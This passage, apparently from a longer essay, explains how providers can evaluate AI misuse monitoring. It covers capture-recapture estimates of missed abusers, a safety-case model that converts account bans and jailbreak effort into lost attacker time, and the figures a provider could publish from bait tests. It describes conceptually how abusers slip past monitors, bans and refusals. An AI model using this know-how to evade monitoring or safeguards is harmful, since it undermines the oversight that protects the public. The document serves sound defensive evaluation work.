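Suppose the monitor finds 60 abusive accounts in a month, and outside tips and staff investigations lead to 40. Twenty accounts are on both lists. The monitor found 20 of the 40 accounts on the other list, so its detection rate appears to be 50%. If its 60 accounts are half of the total, there are 120 abusers:

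estimated total = 60 × 40 / 20 = 120

The two lists contain 80 different accounts, which leaves about 40 that neither channel found. Even if the method's assumptions hold, the total could be anywhere from about 90 to 146 because of chance.

*Population Size Estimation From Capture-Recapture Studies Using shinyrecap* gives four assumptions behind the two-list version: the population stays the same while the lists are made, the matches between the lists are correct, the lists are independent, and every member has the same chance of being found. All four are doubtful for abusers. For example, they open new accounts during the month, and one person may be on the two lists under different accounts.

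The last assumption causes the most trouble. Careless abusers are likely both to trigger the monitor and to attract outside tips, which makes the overlap large and the estimated total too small. At worst, another 500 careful abusers could exist whom neither channel can find, and the estimate would still be 120 because neither list would change.

The provider's own enforcement can instead make the estimated total too large. If the provider bans an account as soon as the monitor flags it, the account may be gone before anyone sends a tip, which makes the overlap too small. The provider can reduce this problem by running both searches over the same month of stored traffic, if it has the right to keep that traffic.

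A third list lets the provider test whether the first two are independent. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* reviews studies that used health records to count cases. It strongly recommends using at least three sources, but found only one study that did. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies capture-recapture to AI agent actions missing from logs, though only on synthetic data.

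Despite these problems, capture-recapture is a useful check on the bait. The monitor flagged 80% of the bait accounts. If it catches only 50% of real abusers as estimated by this method, the bait was probably too easy. The true gap may be even wider, because the estimate is too high when the detection methods tend to catch the same easy cases.

### Turning a ban into lost time

A detection rate doesn't measure how much harm a provider's safeguards prevent. In their safety case, Clymer and colleagues try to connect the two by measuring how much extra time an abuser must spend because of the safeguards.

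The imaginary developer tests account bans separately from its other safeguards. If it kept banning the testers, they would spend less time looking for ways past the model's refusals and filters, and the results would vary more. The developer therefore runs two tests:

1. In the main test, the testers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, with bans switched off. The developer tells them each time it would have banned them, and adds a time penalty to their score.
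2. In the ban test, a separate team tries to get past the identity checks and open new accounts. Its results determine the size of the penalty. Experts adjust the penalty for methods that the team can't legally try, such as using a stolen identity.

Together, the tests give the total time an abuser would lose to the safeguards while getting a given number of answers. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives a practical reason for this approach: testing every safeguard at once is often difficult.

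Clymer and colleagues then use this equation:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

- r is the number of harmful requests the model has answered.
- Q is how many such requests the abuser would make per day if there were no safeguards.
- E(r) is the total time the abuser loses to safeguards while getting r answers.
- p_pre(t) is the abuser's chance of success after t days with an unprotected model.
- p_post(t) is the chance after t days with a protected one.

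Suppose an abuser needs 100 answers and would request five a day. With an unprotected model, this takes 100 / 5 = 20 days and gives a 2% chance of success. With safeguards, the abuser loses 25 days finding wording that works and 15 days to three bans, at five days per new account, so E(100) is 40 days. The abuser now needs 60 days to reach the same 2% chance:

p_post(20 + 40) = p_pre(20) = 2%

If the ban test showed that opening a new account takes only an hour, the three bans would delay the abuser by three hours instead of 15 days. The abuser would reach the 2% chance after about 45 days. The bans would add little protection, even if the monitor caught the abuser every time.

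The extra time reduces risk because some people give up. Suppose there are ten attempts a year. Eight people give up after 60 days and two after 180. The table uses invented chances of success:

| Situation | Chance after 60 days | Chance after 180 days | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 1% | 5% | 0.18 |
| Unprotected model | 10% | 30% | 1.40 |
| Protected model | 2% | 10% | 0.36 |

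The model's contribution to the risk is the number of successes a year with the protected model minus the number without it, or 0.36 − 0.18 = 0.18. Multiplying this by the expected damage per success gives the extra harm.

The paper's second equation, for the risk with no AI model, has a misprint. It uses p_pre where it should use p_none, the chance of success without AI. As printed, it would make the extra risk 0.36 − 1.40 = −1.04, meaning that releasing the model would prevent about one attack a year.

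Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs and say that some of its assumptions are false. One false assumption is that an AI model affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. But a ban could also frighten someone into stopping, and an abuser who automates the search for a jailbreak may hardly notice the lost time. The method also works poorly when a few answers are enough to cause serious harm.

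The developer repeats the tests after release, because someone may discover a trick that suddenly makes the safeguards useless. In one simulation, the risk took three months to rise above the acceptable level after such a discovery. Fixing the problem within one month, as the developer had promised, would have been fast enough in that case, but the developer would need to respond sooner to a faster kind of attack.

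A bait test can check whether reviewers open a flagged case and whether anyone carries out the ban, which these two tests leave out. In the main test, people learn only when the developer would have banned them. In the 60-account example, 18 flagged accounts escaped a ban at the review and enforcement stages. A developer that assumed every flag led to a ban would overestimate how much time abusers lose.

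### What a provider should publish

Outsiders have little evidence for judging providers' monitoring. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers vary widely in how much they share about safeguards and monitoring. In 2025, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* found no public evaluations of the main AI companies' in-house monitors.

Reporting the exact number of harmful cases and the number of trials would be a good start. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found only one result that gave both numbers. That result, in Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model, was four harmful cases among 328 prompts. But Anthropic had collected five answers to each prompt, so readers could not work out how often a single answer was harmful.

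A provider that runs a bait test should publish:

- the original claim and pass mark, with the date it set them;
- the number of bait accounts and templates for each misuse type and difficulty level;
- how many accounts got through each stage, with confidence intervals;
- how many it suspended within fixed times, and how many harmful answers they received first;
- the same results for the lookalikes, including lesser penalties;
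- who wrote the bait, who knew about the test, and which services or customers it left out.

GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* proposes similar figures for companies that monitor their own AI agents, including how many planted transcripts reach human review, how many the reviewers escalate and how long detection takes.

The provider can keep the prompts, alarm thresholds and identifying details of the bait private, since abusers could learn from them. An independent auditor can check this private information and confirm that the published counts match the logs.

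The provider should also publish the results of every test it runs, including the poor ones. Suppose it catches 50% of bait accounts on average and runs five separate tests with ten accounts each. It has about a 25% chance of catching eight or more of the ten in at least one test. If it published only that test, readers would see a detection rate of at least 80%.
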